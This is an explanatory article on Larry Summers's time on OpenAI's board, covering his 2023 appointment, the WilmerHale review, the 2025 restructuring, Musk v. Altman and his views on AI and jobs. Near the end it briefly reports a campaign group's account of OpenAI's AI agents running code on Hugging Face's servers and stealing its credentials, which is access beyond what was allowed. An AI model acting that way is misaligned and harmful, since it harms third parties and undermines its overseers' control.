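# Larry Summers on the OpenAI board, November 2023 to November 2025

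## How did Larry Summers come to join OpenAI's board?

Larry Summers is an American economist who led the US Treasury from 1999 to 2001 and Harvard University from 2001 to 2006. In November 2023 he became a director of OpenAI, the San Francisco organisation that makes ChatGPT. OpenAI's board had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November, and nearly all the staff then threatened to leave. As a condition of Altman's return, both sides accepted a three-member board that included Summers.

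### Summers before OpenAI

Harvard gave Summers tenure at 28, and in 1993 he won the John Bates Clark Medal, one of the highest honours in economics. By then he had moved to Washington. He was chief economist of the World Bank, then joined the Treasury and rose to secretary under President Clinton. In 2009 and 2010 he directed President Obama's National Economic Council, the White House office that coordinates economic policy.

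He was also a paid adviser to companies. The hedge fund D. E. Shaw paid him $5.2 million in 2008 for one day's work a week, according to Axios' *Who is Larry Summers, the controversial pick to join OpenAI's board*. By 2023 he sat on the boards of the payments company Block, the software firm Skillsoft and the property technology firm Doma. Since 2011 he had also advised Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had invested in OpenAI. Confino (2023) listed these posts in *Larry Summers, who more and more thinks ‘ChatGPT is coming for the cognitive class’* but still called him the "surprise addition" to OpenAI's board. Bloomberg's *Larry Summers Jumps to Center of AI Stage With OpenAI Board Seat* (2023) pointed out that he had said little about AI, and that most of it concerned jobs.

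### A charity in control of a business

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In 2019 Altman created a for-profit subsidiary to take money from investors, starting with $1 billion from Microsoft. The subsidiary was a "capped-profit" company, which means its investors could earn returns only up to a set limit. The nonprofit's board still controlled the whole organization. Microsoft had committed $13 billion by 2023 and owned a minority stake, but it had no seat on that board and no say in who ran the company. The directors could dismiss Altman without consulting any investor, as Confino (2023) explained during the crisis in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*.

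As directors of a charity, OpenAI's board members owed their duty to its stated purpose, rather than to the company and its shareholders as directors of an ordinary company do. That purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. On the afternoon of the dismissal, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. Helen Toner, one of the directors, replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission. The exchange comes from *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's reprint of a December 2023 New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 25 people.

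### Five days in November

Departures had shrunk the board from nine members to six by the autumn of 2023. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever had helped to found OpenAI. The other three came from outside the company. Toner worked on AI policy at Georgetown University, Tasha McCauley was an adjunct scientist at the Rand Corporation, and Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora. Altman and some of his colleagues had clashed over who should fill the three empty seats well before the board's make-up became the main obstacle to a settlement.

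On 16 November Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman, and they told him the next day. In public they said only that he "was not consistently candid in his communications" with them. According to Transformer's *Book Review*, two 2025 books, Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* and Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, largely agree that senior executives had complained to the directors about Altman's dishonesty and manipulation, and that the directors had also caught him lying to them. Toner later testified that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, the Daily Journal reported.

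The directors lost support by staying silent in those first days. More than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they might follow Altman to Microsoft, whose chief executive, Satya Nadella, had offered them all jobs. Sutskever signed it too. Fortune (2023) reported that the directors had by then agreed in principle to step down but had not done so, and were vetting possible successors themselves. On 19 November Altman's side suggested candidates including Penny Pritzker, a former commerce secretary, and Diane Greene, a founder of the software company VMware. The talks failed. The two sides also disagreed over whether Altman should get his board seat back and whether a law firm should review his conduct.

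Two days later, in the early hours of 22 November, OpenAI announced "an agreement in principle", Gordon (2023) reported in *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO*. Altman would return as chief executive without a board seat. The initial board would consist of Summers, D'Angelo and, as chair, Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats.

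### The text thread of 21 November

The closest view of how Summers got onto that list comes from a text thread between Altman, Nadella and two other Microsoft executives, president Brad Smith and chief technology officer Kevin Scott. The thread became public through *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's shift to a for-profit model. An earlier release blacked out the names of the people discussed, but a version with many of them restored came into evidence during Nadella's testimony in Oakland in 2026. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, published an account of that version.

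Altman was negotiating his return and wanted Microsoft's opinion on possible directors. Microsoft quickly rejected some of them. Scott gave Greene, who had also run Google's cloud business, a "strong, strong no". Scott suggested Bing Gordon, a venture capitalist from the video game industry, but dropped the idea when Nadella brought up Gordon's connections with Amazon, where he had been a director for 14 years. Nadella later testified that he had objected to both because of their ties to companies that compete with Microsoft in AI.

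Other candidates were better received. Nadella proposed Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former head of the Gates Foundation, and Ursula Burns, former head of Xerox. Smith suggested Anne Sweeney, former head of Disney's television group, and Leslie Kilgore, former marketing chief of Netflix. Scott called Belinda Johnson, a former chief operating officer of Airbnb, "great", and gave a longer list that included the president of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, a co-founder of the ticketing company Eventbrite and a former chief executive of LinkedIn. He also offered to leave Microsoft for six months and do the job himself, though he added that he was "not really serious", and Nadella gave that message a thumbs-down.

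None of these people joined the initial board. By the evening Altman was proposing a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with himself as chief executive but not a director. Smith objected that Summers was smart "but so mercurial", and too risky a choice. Altman made no real attempt to defend him, but said he would accept the arrangement given his conversations with Summers and where the talks stood. "it's bullshit but i want to save this", he wrote, and asked whether the Microsoft executives could accept it. Nadella asked, "Can I call Larry tonight?", and Altman sent him the number.

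Altman was describing a concession, but it is unclear from the wording what he was calling bullshit. He may have meant Summers, since he was answering Smith's complaint about him, or equally the whole package, which kept Altman off a board he had sat on the week before.

Summers took the calls at his home near Boston. According to the Times investigation in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, he spoke with D'Angelo, Altman, Nadella and others, who questioned him about AI and management. He asked them what had gone wrong at OpenAI and said he wanted to be sure he could act as a broker.

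### Who proposed him, and why

The thread shows Altman bringing Summers's name to Microsoft, but not where he got it. The Times investigation reports that D'Angelo, the only director on both the old and new boards, suggested Summers when he and Altman talked on 21 November to break the impasse, and that Altman "liked the idea".

The two records are compatible on the order of events, since D'Angelo could have made the suggestion and Altman passed it on, but they conflict on how enthusiastic Altman was. The thread is probably better evidence on that point, because it contains his own words from the same day, while the Times relied on what people said afterwards. But Altman was writing to allies who had just objected to Summers, so he had some reason to sound reluctant.

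According to Hao's book, as summarized in Reformed Journal's *The rules don’t apply. We’re not a typical company* (2026), Altman needed to fill the seats with famous, respected people who would improve OpenAI's image and keep investors confident, and Summers fitted. Fortune (2025) likewise attributed his nomination to his ties to Wall Street and Washington, without saying who nominated him. Reassuring investors is a plausible reason for wanting a former Treasury secretary. But the idea that Altman picked Summers for his own purposes fits poorly with a message in which Altman asks his allies to put up with Summers.

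The outgoing directors, by contrast, made it a condition of Altman's return that new members be able to control him, the Times found, and they had first encouraged the choice of Taylor. Summers's arrival then pushed Altman to give up his demand for a seat and to accept an independent investigation of his leadership. The talks had failed on 19 November partly over those two points, so the outgoing directors got something substantial in exchange for their seats. It seems likely that they saw Summers himself as a check on Altman, given what they had asked for and who suggested him, but the Times article quotes none of them on the question.

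Summers's reasons for joining are the least documented. He declined to tell Axios why he had joined, how long he meant to stay or what he hoped to achieve. In a published message to staff, Altman thanked Summers as one of four people who had "put their lives on hold" during the crisis. That suggests Summers did more to help settle the crisis than agree to join the board.

### Microsoft's influence

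Microsoft did not want a repeat of Altman's firing on 17 November. Three days later, Nadella said in an interview that "surprises are bad" and signalled that Microsoft would play a bigger role in OpenAI's governance (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes*). Microsoft's leaders only partly understood what had happened. In an email of 19 November, which Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026) reproduces from the court record, Scott told colleagues that their "best understanding" was that Sutskever had been increasingly at odds with Altman.

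Accounts differ on whether Microsoft wanted a board seat. *Microsoft Eyes Seat on OpenAI's Revamped Board*, by Holmes and Clark, reported that it was considering either a full seat or a non-voting observer's role. Fortune (2023), citing The Verge, reported that both Altman and Microsoft wanted seats on the larger board that the first three directors would recruit. Nadella has since said that Microsoft did not want a seat. Microsoft eventually got the observer's role.

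At the trial, Musk's lawyers used the thread to argue that Microsoft had steered the board of a charity in which it held no formal position. This argument supported their claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach its charitable trust, the obligation to use donations for the purpose promised to donors. Nadella answered that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions, GeekWire reported.

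Microsoft's president argued against Summers, who got the seat anyway, so the thread does not show Microsoft choosing him. It does show Altman asking for Microsoft's assent, and Nadella arranging to speak to a prospective director of the charity before the deal closed, which is considerable access for an investor without governance rights. The discussion of other candidates offers more support for Musk's side. Microsoft flatly refused Greene, who never joined, although the old board had not agreed to her either. Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella suggested, became a director in March 2024. Whatever Microsoft's role, Altman was helping to select the people who would supervise him and oversee the inquiry into his dismissal.

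Musk's attorney also asked Nadella why none of the people he had suggested came from a safety background. Nadella said he did not think safety was the problem, and that the board needed "the right sort of maturity to make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up". The question had some basis, because the settlement removed Toner and McCauley, who had both worked on AI policy, and Sutskever, who feared that AI could wipe out humanity. D'Angelo, who stayed, shared the worry that AI could become more intelligent than people, according to the Times. Emmett Shear, who was interim chief executive during the last days of the crisis and advocated slow and careful development, thought the deal was the path that "maximized safety".

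### Reactions to the appointment

Nadella publicly welcomed the new board as a first step towards "more stable, well-informed, and effective governance", without mentioning his colleague's doubts. *3 problems with the new OpenAI board* (MacLellan, 2023) reported complaints from specialists in corporate boards that it was too small, had no women, and lacked expertise in AI, law and cybersecurity. Greg Lau, who advises boards at the recruitment firm RSR Partners, expected Summers and Taylor to bring "a sense of order" but wanted directors who really understood the technology. The absence of women looks odder now that the thread is public. Of the 14 people GeekWire named from the brainstorm, counting Scott, ten were women.

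Critics on the left objected to Summers personally. Jeff Hauser, who runs the Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks corporate influence in government, said there was "no greater indication that OpenAI is unserious about the interests of humanity". The economist and journalist Nomi Prins told her followers that Summers bore more blame than anyone for the 2008 financial crisis, Common Dreams reported. In the 1990s he had fought tighter regulation of derivatives, financial contracts that later helped spread the losses. Prins also brought up his 2005 speech at Harvard about women's aptitude for science, for which he had apologised. Axios judged him "very smart, often wrong, and never in doubt". It covered much of the same history and also mentioned his reported friendship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

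The derivatives complaint is the most relevant to the job. OpenAI's directors were supposed to restrain a fast-growing business for the public's benefit, and Summers was well known for his decision to leave derivatives unregulated when that market was growing fast. His defenders could point to his long experience of government and financial crises, which nobody else on the initial board had. OpenAI needed some of that experience immediately, since Altman wrote in his message that the three directors would recruit a more diverse board, improve the company's governance and oversee an independent review of the events that had led to the new board.

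## What did Summers do as a director?

Summers's work on the board is best documented for his first months, when he and Taylor oversaw the inquiry into Altman's dismissal. After that, his name appears on one published article and in the nonprofit's tax returns. OpenAI told the US tax authorities that it keeps records of its board and committee meetings, but it has not published them, so most of what follows can be attributed only to the board as a whole.

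### The WilmerHale review

The new board gave the inquiry to a special committee of Taylor and Summers, leaving out D'Angelo, who had voted for the dismissal. In an update dated 8 December 2023 and published by OpenAI, Taylor said the committee had interviewed several leading law firms and chosen Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale.

The lawyers took three months. According to OpenAI's March 2024 announcement, they interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, executives and the old board's advisers, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They examined complaints that had reached the old board and others they came across themselves, and briefed Taylor and Summers several times during the review.

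WilmerHale concluded that a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board had led to his dismissal. It found that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of AI development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors, customers and partners. It criticized the board for acting quickly, without warning the people most affected, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. The firm found that the board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

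Taylor and Summers then recommended that the full board endorse rehiring Altman and Brockman, and the committee expressed full confidence in both men. Taylor announced that the board had "unanimously concluded" that they were the right leaders. This is the clearest position Summers took on any decision as a director.

The findings are narrower than that endorsement. A board can have good reason to dismiss a chief executive even when his conduct does not require it. WilmerHale also found that the old board's public statement, which said Altman was not "consistently candid", accurately gave the directors' reasons, though this does not settle whether they were right about him.

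OpenAI published only a summary, which, as Gerut's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) pointed out, did not explain what caused the loss of trust. Sources disagree about whether a full report existed. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) said the lawyers had submitted one, but Tech Brew, summarizing a later New Yorker investigation, said the inquiry never produced a written report. OpenAI's own account mentions briefings but no document, which fits the New Yorker's version better. If the lawyers reported only orally, the other directors may have relied heavily on what Taylor and Summers told them.

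Some of the missing detail came out at the trial of *Musk v. Altman* in 2026. In a recorded deposition, McCauley described lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior staff, and said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to the California news site Piedmont Exedra. Toner's deposition also concerned honesty and candor. Sutskever testified that he had prepared a document listing incidents involving Altman, whom he accused of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. Lopatto (2026) reported in The Verge that Sutskever thought this behaviour made safe AGI harder to build.

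Sutskever's evidence deserves particular weight because he had little reason to damage OpenAI. He had changed sides within days of the dismissal, and he valued his stake in the company at about $7 billion, according to Wang (2026) in *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Altman told the court he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Asked whether he had misled people in business, he answered, "I do not think so", DW reported.

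This testimony is probably consistent with WilmerHale's finding about safety. The directors may have had no particular dangerous product in mind but still thought they could not oversee a risky technology through a chief executive they did not believe. Taylor also testified, but the published reports of his testimony cover Musk's takeover bid, the restructuring and OpenAI's losses, not the review.

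### The reply in The Economist

On 26 May 2024 Toner and McCauley defended Altman's dismissal in a guest article for The Economist. They argued that events since their departure were a bad sign for OpenAI's attempt to govern itself, citing Altman's return to the board and the loss of senior safety staff. Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine four days later. The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) reported both sides.

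*OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks*, a LessWrong post, reproduces a passage in which they wrote that they did "not accept the claims" of the two former directors, Toner and McCauley. They said that the old board, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to serve, and that their first step had been to commission the review. They quoted WilmerHale's finding that the dismissal had not arisen from safety concerns. They also said that in six months of almost daily contact with the company they had found Altman "highly forthcoming", a phrase that Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024) put in its headline.

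The reply is strongest on procedure, because outside lawyers had examined the dismissal and heard from the people who ordered it, and the former directors' article did not change that. It is weaker on the main complaint, Altman's honesty. Even if safety concerns did not cause the dismissal, Altman may not have told the directors the truth. Taylor and Summers could vouch for how he had treated them, but they had known him as a chief executive only since the crisis, when he had good reason to keep his board well informed.

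They also answered Toner's complaint that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. They wrote that ChatGPT had started as a research project, built on a model that had already been available for months. That may explain why management thought the launch unimportant, but it does not contradict her complaint.

The AI critic Gary Marcus doubted that the reply was written in good faith. In *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, he argued that the old directors had shown good faith by giving up their seats and restoring Altman rather than letting the company collapse. Taylor had conceded much the same in March, telling reporters that WilmerHale had found the old board "acted in good faith". The evidence now public supports the former directors' account of why they lost trust in Altman. It does not settle whether they should have dismissed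 him for it, or in the way they did, and WilmerHale's criticisms of their haste still stand.

### A larger board

After the review, the board grew from three members to seven. Altman returned, and Sue Desmond-Hellmann joined along with Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony, and Fidji Simo, then head of the grocery delivery company Instacart. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, joined in June 2024, and Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, joined in August. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 lists nine voting members, eight of them independent.

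The board also adopted new governance guidelines, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous whistleblower hotline. The conflict-of-interest policy was relevant to Summers, who was a longtime adviser to Andreessen Horowitz, an OpenAI investor, when he joined the board. According to the tax return, directors had to disclose such interests every year, but their disclosures are not public.

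OpenAI has publicly placed Summers on only one committee, the special committee that ran the review. In March 2024 the board announced a Mission & Strategy committee without naming its members. In May it created a Safety and Security Committee led by Taylor, D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman. That committee spent 90 days on recommendations about matters such as independent governance and security, and OpenAI adopted them. Kolter then became chair and Altman left. OpenAI did not name Summers as a member before or after these changes.

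Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors had worried her because they lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the people they replaced. Kolter's arrival partly addressed that concern. But OpenAI dissolved Campbell's team at the end of 2024, and she left the company.

The tax return lists Summers as a director working five hours a week. It lists the same hours for every other outside director, so the figure looks more like a standard estimate than a record of time worked. He received $143,702 for the year, or about $550 an hour at five hours a week. Taylor, D'Angelo and Desmond-Hellmann received $140,000 each.

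Summers received nothing for 2023, according to ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a database of the nonprofit's filings. The filings show that Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo also went unpaid in 2022, although two other directors received $75,000 each. By 2024 it was normal for OpenAI's outside directors to be paid, and the money came from the businesses that the nonprofit controls. Companies usually pay their directors, but most charities do not. Directors still count as independent on the tax form if they receive reasonable fees for serving on the board.

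### The restructuring

Under OpenAI's capped-profit structure, any profit above the investors' caps belonged to the nonprofit. The restructuring removed the caps, and for a few months the board also planned to give up control of the business.

OpenAI announced the plan on 27 December 2024. Its for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The corporation would run OpenAI, and the nonprofit would hold shares in it and concentrate on charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. Independent financial advisers would value the nonprofit's interest. The nonprofit would have exchanged its control and its claim on future profits for a stake whose size OpenAI had not yet stated.

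The announcement attributed the plan to the board, and no part of it to Summers individually. No published document shows that he worked on it, though his experience would have made him an obvious person to consult on a financial transaction of this size.

On 10 February 2025 Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. Taylor had faced a Musk bid before, as chair of Twitter's board during the takeover of that company (Meyer 2025, *Bret Taylor faced off against Elon Musk in the Twitter takeover drama*). Whatever Musk's motives, the new bid was awkward for OpenAI because the company had promised the nonprofit fair value for its interest, and whatever the nonprofit received could now be compared with an outside offer.

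Taylor announced on 14 February that the board had rejected the bid unanimously. That implies Summers opposed the sale, though he gave no public explanation. At the trial Taylor said the directors had thought it inappropriate for one person to control OpenAI's mission. He also found it contradictory that Musk was suing over the nonprofit's purpose while trying to buy it with a group of for-profit investors.

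On 5 May 2025 the board changed course and said the nonprofit would keep control of the business, though the caps would still be removed. Taylor said the directors decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Both officials had power over the outcome because they supervise charities in their states, and the nonprofit is a Delaware corporation based in California. It is hard to say how far the directors changed their minds and how far they yielded to the regulators, and nothing public shows which way Summers argued.

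OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had signed a memorandum of understanding with the company, and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, stated that she did not object. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of the new corporation. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation's shares were worth about $130 billion, and it will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

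The Foundation gave up its claim on profits above the old caps. In return it gained shares that it could sell, and it kept the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. It holds that power through special voting rights, because it owns only a minority of the shares. The terms agreed with the attorneys general also require the corporation's directors to consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. The Safety and Security Committee remains part of the Foundation and can stop the release of a model.

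Summers was still a director that day and left three weeks later. OpenAI did not publish a vote, so the October terms, like the December plan and the May reversal, are best attributed to the board as a whole.

### Whether the nonprofit got a fair deal

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, made the most detailed case against the terms as an expert witness for Musk. He testified that the nonprofit had twice given up significant value without properly assessing what it got in return. The first time was Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, before Summers joined. The second was the 2025 restructuring, which also expanded Microsoft's claim on future revenue if OpenAI achieves AGI. Musk's lawyers paid Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he based his opinions on facts they still had to prove.

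Microsoft's lawyer answered that the nonprofit's stake was now worth about $200 billion, and asked what part of its mission the nonprofit could not afford to pursue. Schizer replied that the nonprofit could have had more with a more careful board. The stake's value shows that the nonprofit is rich, but not that it got a fair price.

Taylor gave a more practical defence, testifying that the restructuring let the Foundation sell shares to pay for its work, including research on Alzheimer's disease. The 2024 tax return supports him by showing how little the nonprofit had to spend before the restructuring. The nonprofit ended that year with $14.7 million in assets and had made $7.6 million in grants, of which about $4.9 million went to research on controlling very powerful AI. It formally controlled one of the world's most valuable private companies, but it could not easily turn that control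 into money for charity.

Other critics were more concerned with control than with price. Shivon Zilis, a former director who had voted for Microsoft's 2023 investment, testified that after Nadella helped to restore Altman, the nonprofit's protection seemed to have "lost its teeth". She is the mother of four of Musk's children and was at first his co-plaintiff, so she was not a neutral witness. Another objection is that the Foundation and the corporation have nearly the same directors. The terms with Delaware require only two of the Foundation's directors to stay off the corporation's board, and give OpenAI a year to comply. When the two organizations' interests diverge, most of the people deciding will owe duties to both.

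Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that had urged the attorneys general to stop the restructuring, described an attack in which OpenAI's AI agents ran code on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and stole its internal credentials. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. The attack happened after Summers had left, and a board may miss such a failure under any ownership structure, but it is relevant to whether the oversight powers that the nonprofit kept in 2025 work in practice.

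### The outcome of *Musk v. Altman*

Musk had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. He sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves by turning the organization towards profit. He accused Microsoft of helping them. Summers was not a defendant. Musk wanted up to $134 billion in damages, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and the reversal of the October 2025 restructuring, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. The restructuring was the largest decision the board made while Summers was a director.

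OpenAI disputed that there was any trust to breach. Its lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury that Musk had placed no restrictions on his donations and that nobody had promised him OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. Sutskever, who had given damaging evidence about Altman, supported the company on this point.

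The nine jurors did not have to choose between these accounts, because on 18 May 2026, after deliberating for about two hours, they unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) reports that they found he had known of OpenAI's plans as early as 2021, which put his 2024 lawsuit outside the three-year limit. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. She said there was so much evidence for it that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot". Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but the judge suggested that he would struggle because the timing was a question of fact (Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026)).

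According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*, the jury had to decide first whether Musk had sued in time, so it did not weigh the merits. No court has therefore decided whether Musk's donations created a charitable trust or whether Altman and Brockman broke one. A finding about what Musk knew in 2021 also does not settle whether the nonprofit received enough for what it gave up in 2025. The attorneys general, who accepted the 2025 terms, are still responsible for making sure OpenAI keeps to them.

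## What did Summers say about AI's risks, jobs and regulation?

Summers seldom discussed OpenAI's decisions in public while he was a director, but he often talked about AI. He expected it to transform the economy within a generation, starting with professional work. He was vaguer about what governments should do, and he said little about the danger that people could lose control of AI systems.

### Which work he expected AI to replace

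Summers made his best-known remark on jobs in April 2023, seven months before he joined the board, when he wrote on X, "More and more, I think ChatGPT is coming for the cognitive class." He made the same point in a video interview that Harvard Kennedy School (2023) dates to 7 April. He argued that earlier machines had mostly taken over routine work, replacing cotton pickers, typists and telephone operators. Confino reported that he thought some of the "hysteria" about AI arose because the people at risk now included those who write articles and their friends. He said AI might do his own job too.

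His usual example was a hospital, where he expected AI to take over the doctor's task of diagnosing a patient from their symptoms before the nurse's task of helping the patient get out of bed. He was still using the example in *The Economics of AI* (2024), an episode of the medical podcast NEJM AI Grand Rounds, where he said AI would do the work of the brilliant diagnostician in the television series *House* before it could hold the hand of a patient going into surgery.

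He concluded that AI was more of a threat to IQ than to EQ, or emotional intelligence. The argument is that if software supplies analysis cheaply, employers have less reason to pay a premium for people who are good at it, and skills that software lacks become relatively more valuable.

In March 2024, Summers told a conference in Hong Kong that AI could replace "almost all forms of human labor" over the next generation and might be the biggest event in economic history since the Industrial Revolution (Daniel, 2024, *Larry Summers, now an OpenAI board member, thinks AI could replace*).

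His own research that year showed little sign of such a change yet. Using more than a century of data, Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) found in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* that the mix of jobs had been changing more slowly than in the past. The periods of dramatic change had followed technologies with uses across the whole economy, such as steam power. They also found that highly paid employment had grown in recent years, and that the share of jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics had risen by more than 50% since 2010. Retail sales jobs had fallen by 25% in a decade, probably because of online shopping. Summers's forecast about AI therefore rested on what he thought the technology could do rather than on a trend he had measured. The findings don't refute the forecast, since most of the data predate ChatGPT.

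### How much growth, and when

In Hong Kong, Summers said he did not expect AI to bring "a productivity miracle in the next three to five years". He attributed the delay to what he called the productivity J-curve. Companies first put years of labour and investment into a new technology. The statistics include those workers but very little output from them, so measured productivity stays flat or dips before it rises. He said tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands, had worked on self-driving cars, and no driver had yet lost a job to one. In an undated interview with GZERO Media, apparently from spring 2023, he had similarly predicted that AI would have less impact than many people feared in the next three years, and more over 10 or 15.

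He took a longer view at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a New York think tank, before the 2024 presidential election. CFR's transcript, *C. Peter McColough Series on International Economics With Lawrence H. Summers*, quotes him as saying that living standards rose by only about 3% a century between 3000 BC and 1500, but by about 2% a year in the leading economies since the 1800s. He said growth had stepped up several times and could do so again. He added that AI might make better AI, whereas earlier inventions such as the wheel could not improve themselves. He saw a 50% chance that history books in 2300 would treat AI as the main story of 2020 to 2040, ahead of Ukraine, the Middle East and China.

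That October he explained where he thought the limits were, in Walker's *Larry Summers — AGI and the Next Industrial Revolution* (2024), a podcast interview. He found growth at ten times today's rate "hard to imagine", because productivity would then double every four years and some things, such as putting up a building, can only go so fast. He also had an argument against growth that keeps accelerating:

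- The economy's productivity growth is an average of the growth in each sector, weighted by the sector's share of the economy.
- When a sector's productivity rises very fast, its prices fall.
- Unless people respond by buying a great deal more, total spending on the sector falls, and so does its share.
- The fastest-improving sectors therefore count for less and less in the average.

A sector with fast productivity growth adds less to overall growth as its share of the economy shrinks. If a sector makes up 20% of the economy and its productivity grows by 10% a year, it adds two percentage points to overall growth. If its share shrinks to 2%, the same 10% adds only 0.2 points. Summers's examples were farming and lighting. Lighting improved by 8 to 10% a year for decades, yet candle-making was a significant industry in the 19th century and nobody now thinks of lighting as one. Conversable Economist's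 *Larry Summers on the Economics of AI* (2024) applied the point to AI, whose share of the economy could shrink as its price plummets.

The argument works as long as people keep paying for things that need human time. Summers thought they would, since "20 minutes of intimacy between two individuals takes 20 minutes". But the argument fits awkwardly with his Hong Kong remark, because the more kinds of labour AI can replace, the fewer slow sectors are left to hold the average down.

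He was just as unconvinced by low estimates. Walker raised a paper in which Daron Acemoglu, who had just won the Nobel prize in economics, predicted that AI would raise productivity by only about 0.6% over ten years. Summers said the analysis left out faster scientific progress and better decisions, and he compared it to IBM's forecast of a world market for five mainframe computers. He gave no estimate of his own. Acemoglu's omission of faster scientific progress matters if AI speeds up research. The IBM comparison is a weaker argument, because people have also expected too much of new technologies.

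Summers then began to expect AI's effects sooner. In October 2024 he guessed that within five years AI would be doing between a quarter and three quarters of AI researchers' tasks. By December he expected it to take on much of the work of AI software developers within a year or two. In a conversation with the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier on 10 September 2025 (Summers, 2025, *Markus' Academy with Lawrence H. Summers*), he reported that leading AI companies expected to replace a substantial part of their programming and research staff within months. He also thought the anecdotal evidence for a productivity boom was stronger than in 1995, when Alan Greenspan, then head of the Federal Reserve, correctly predicted one. He did not call a boom certain, but his view had clearly changed since March 2024, when he expected no miracle in the next three to five years. At most half of that period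 had passed.

### Life with less work

At the Council on Foreign Relations, Summers compared a world of very capable AI to Qatar, where natural resources bring in so much money that people could live comfortably without working. He thought that having such wealth was clearly better than not having it, but that somebody has to decide who is entitled to it, and that people without a vocation may not be happy. He told NEJM AI Grand Rounds that he had never seen a systematic study of people who inherit fortunes, and was not sure their lives were more satisfying than other people's.

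For that reason he doubted the case for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, which some people in AI favour. In September 2025 he preferred broader taxes and more social insurance for groups such as the very old and the disabled. He admitted that he might have found equally clever arguments against Social Security in 1934.

### How the predictions have held up

The early evidence mostly tests his forecast that AI would have a small effect on jobs in the first three years. ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine* (2025), from a Washington think tank that is optimistic about technology, cites an MIT estimate that AI eliminated about 100,000 jobs in 2025, or 0.5% of all layoffs. That fits his forecast, but it cannot test what he said about the next 10 or 15 years or the next generation. Layoff counts also omit people whom companies never hire, so they could understate the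 effect on graduates looking for a first professional job, who are part of the cognitive class he had in mind.

There is less agreement on which workers gain most from AI. In one study that ITIF describes, AI raised productivity more for skilled telemarketers than for less-skilled ones. In another, less-skilled workers gained 30% and more-skilled workers 15%. If the second pattern were common, AI would be eroding the advantage of expertise, roughly as Summers expected, though neither study shows whether experts would keep their jobs.

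The evidence on Summers's claim about emotional intelligence is mixed. Chatbots consistently outscore people on tests of it, according to Psychiatric Times' *How Can We Make Supersmart Chatbots More Emotionally Intelligent?* (2026), but in real conversations, especially with vulnerable people, they often misread emotions or validate dangerous ones. Summers seems to have been wrong if EQ means answering questions about feelings correctly, but closer to right if it means looking after someone. These comparisons also leave out that his nurse, unlike a chatbot, could be physically present.

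### Government and regulation

On 1 December 2023, two days into the job, Summers said OpenAI had to be a "corporation with a conscience". He said in Bloomberg's *Larry Summers Says OpenAI Technology ‘Extraordinarily Important’* (2023) that it should be ready to cooperate with officials on regulation, national security and the development of the technology. He did not yet have a plan for governing the company safely and was still waiting for his introductory documents.

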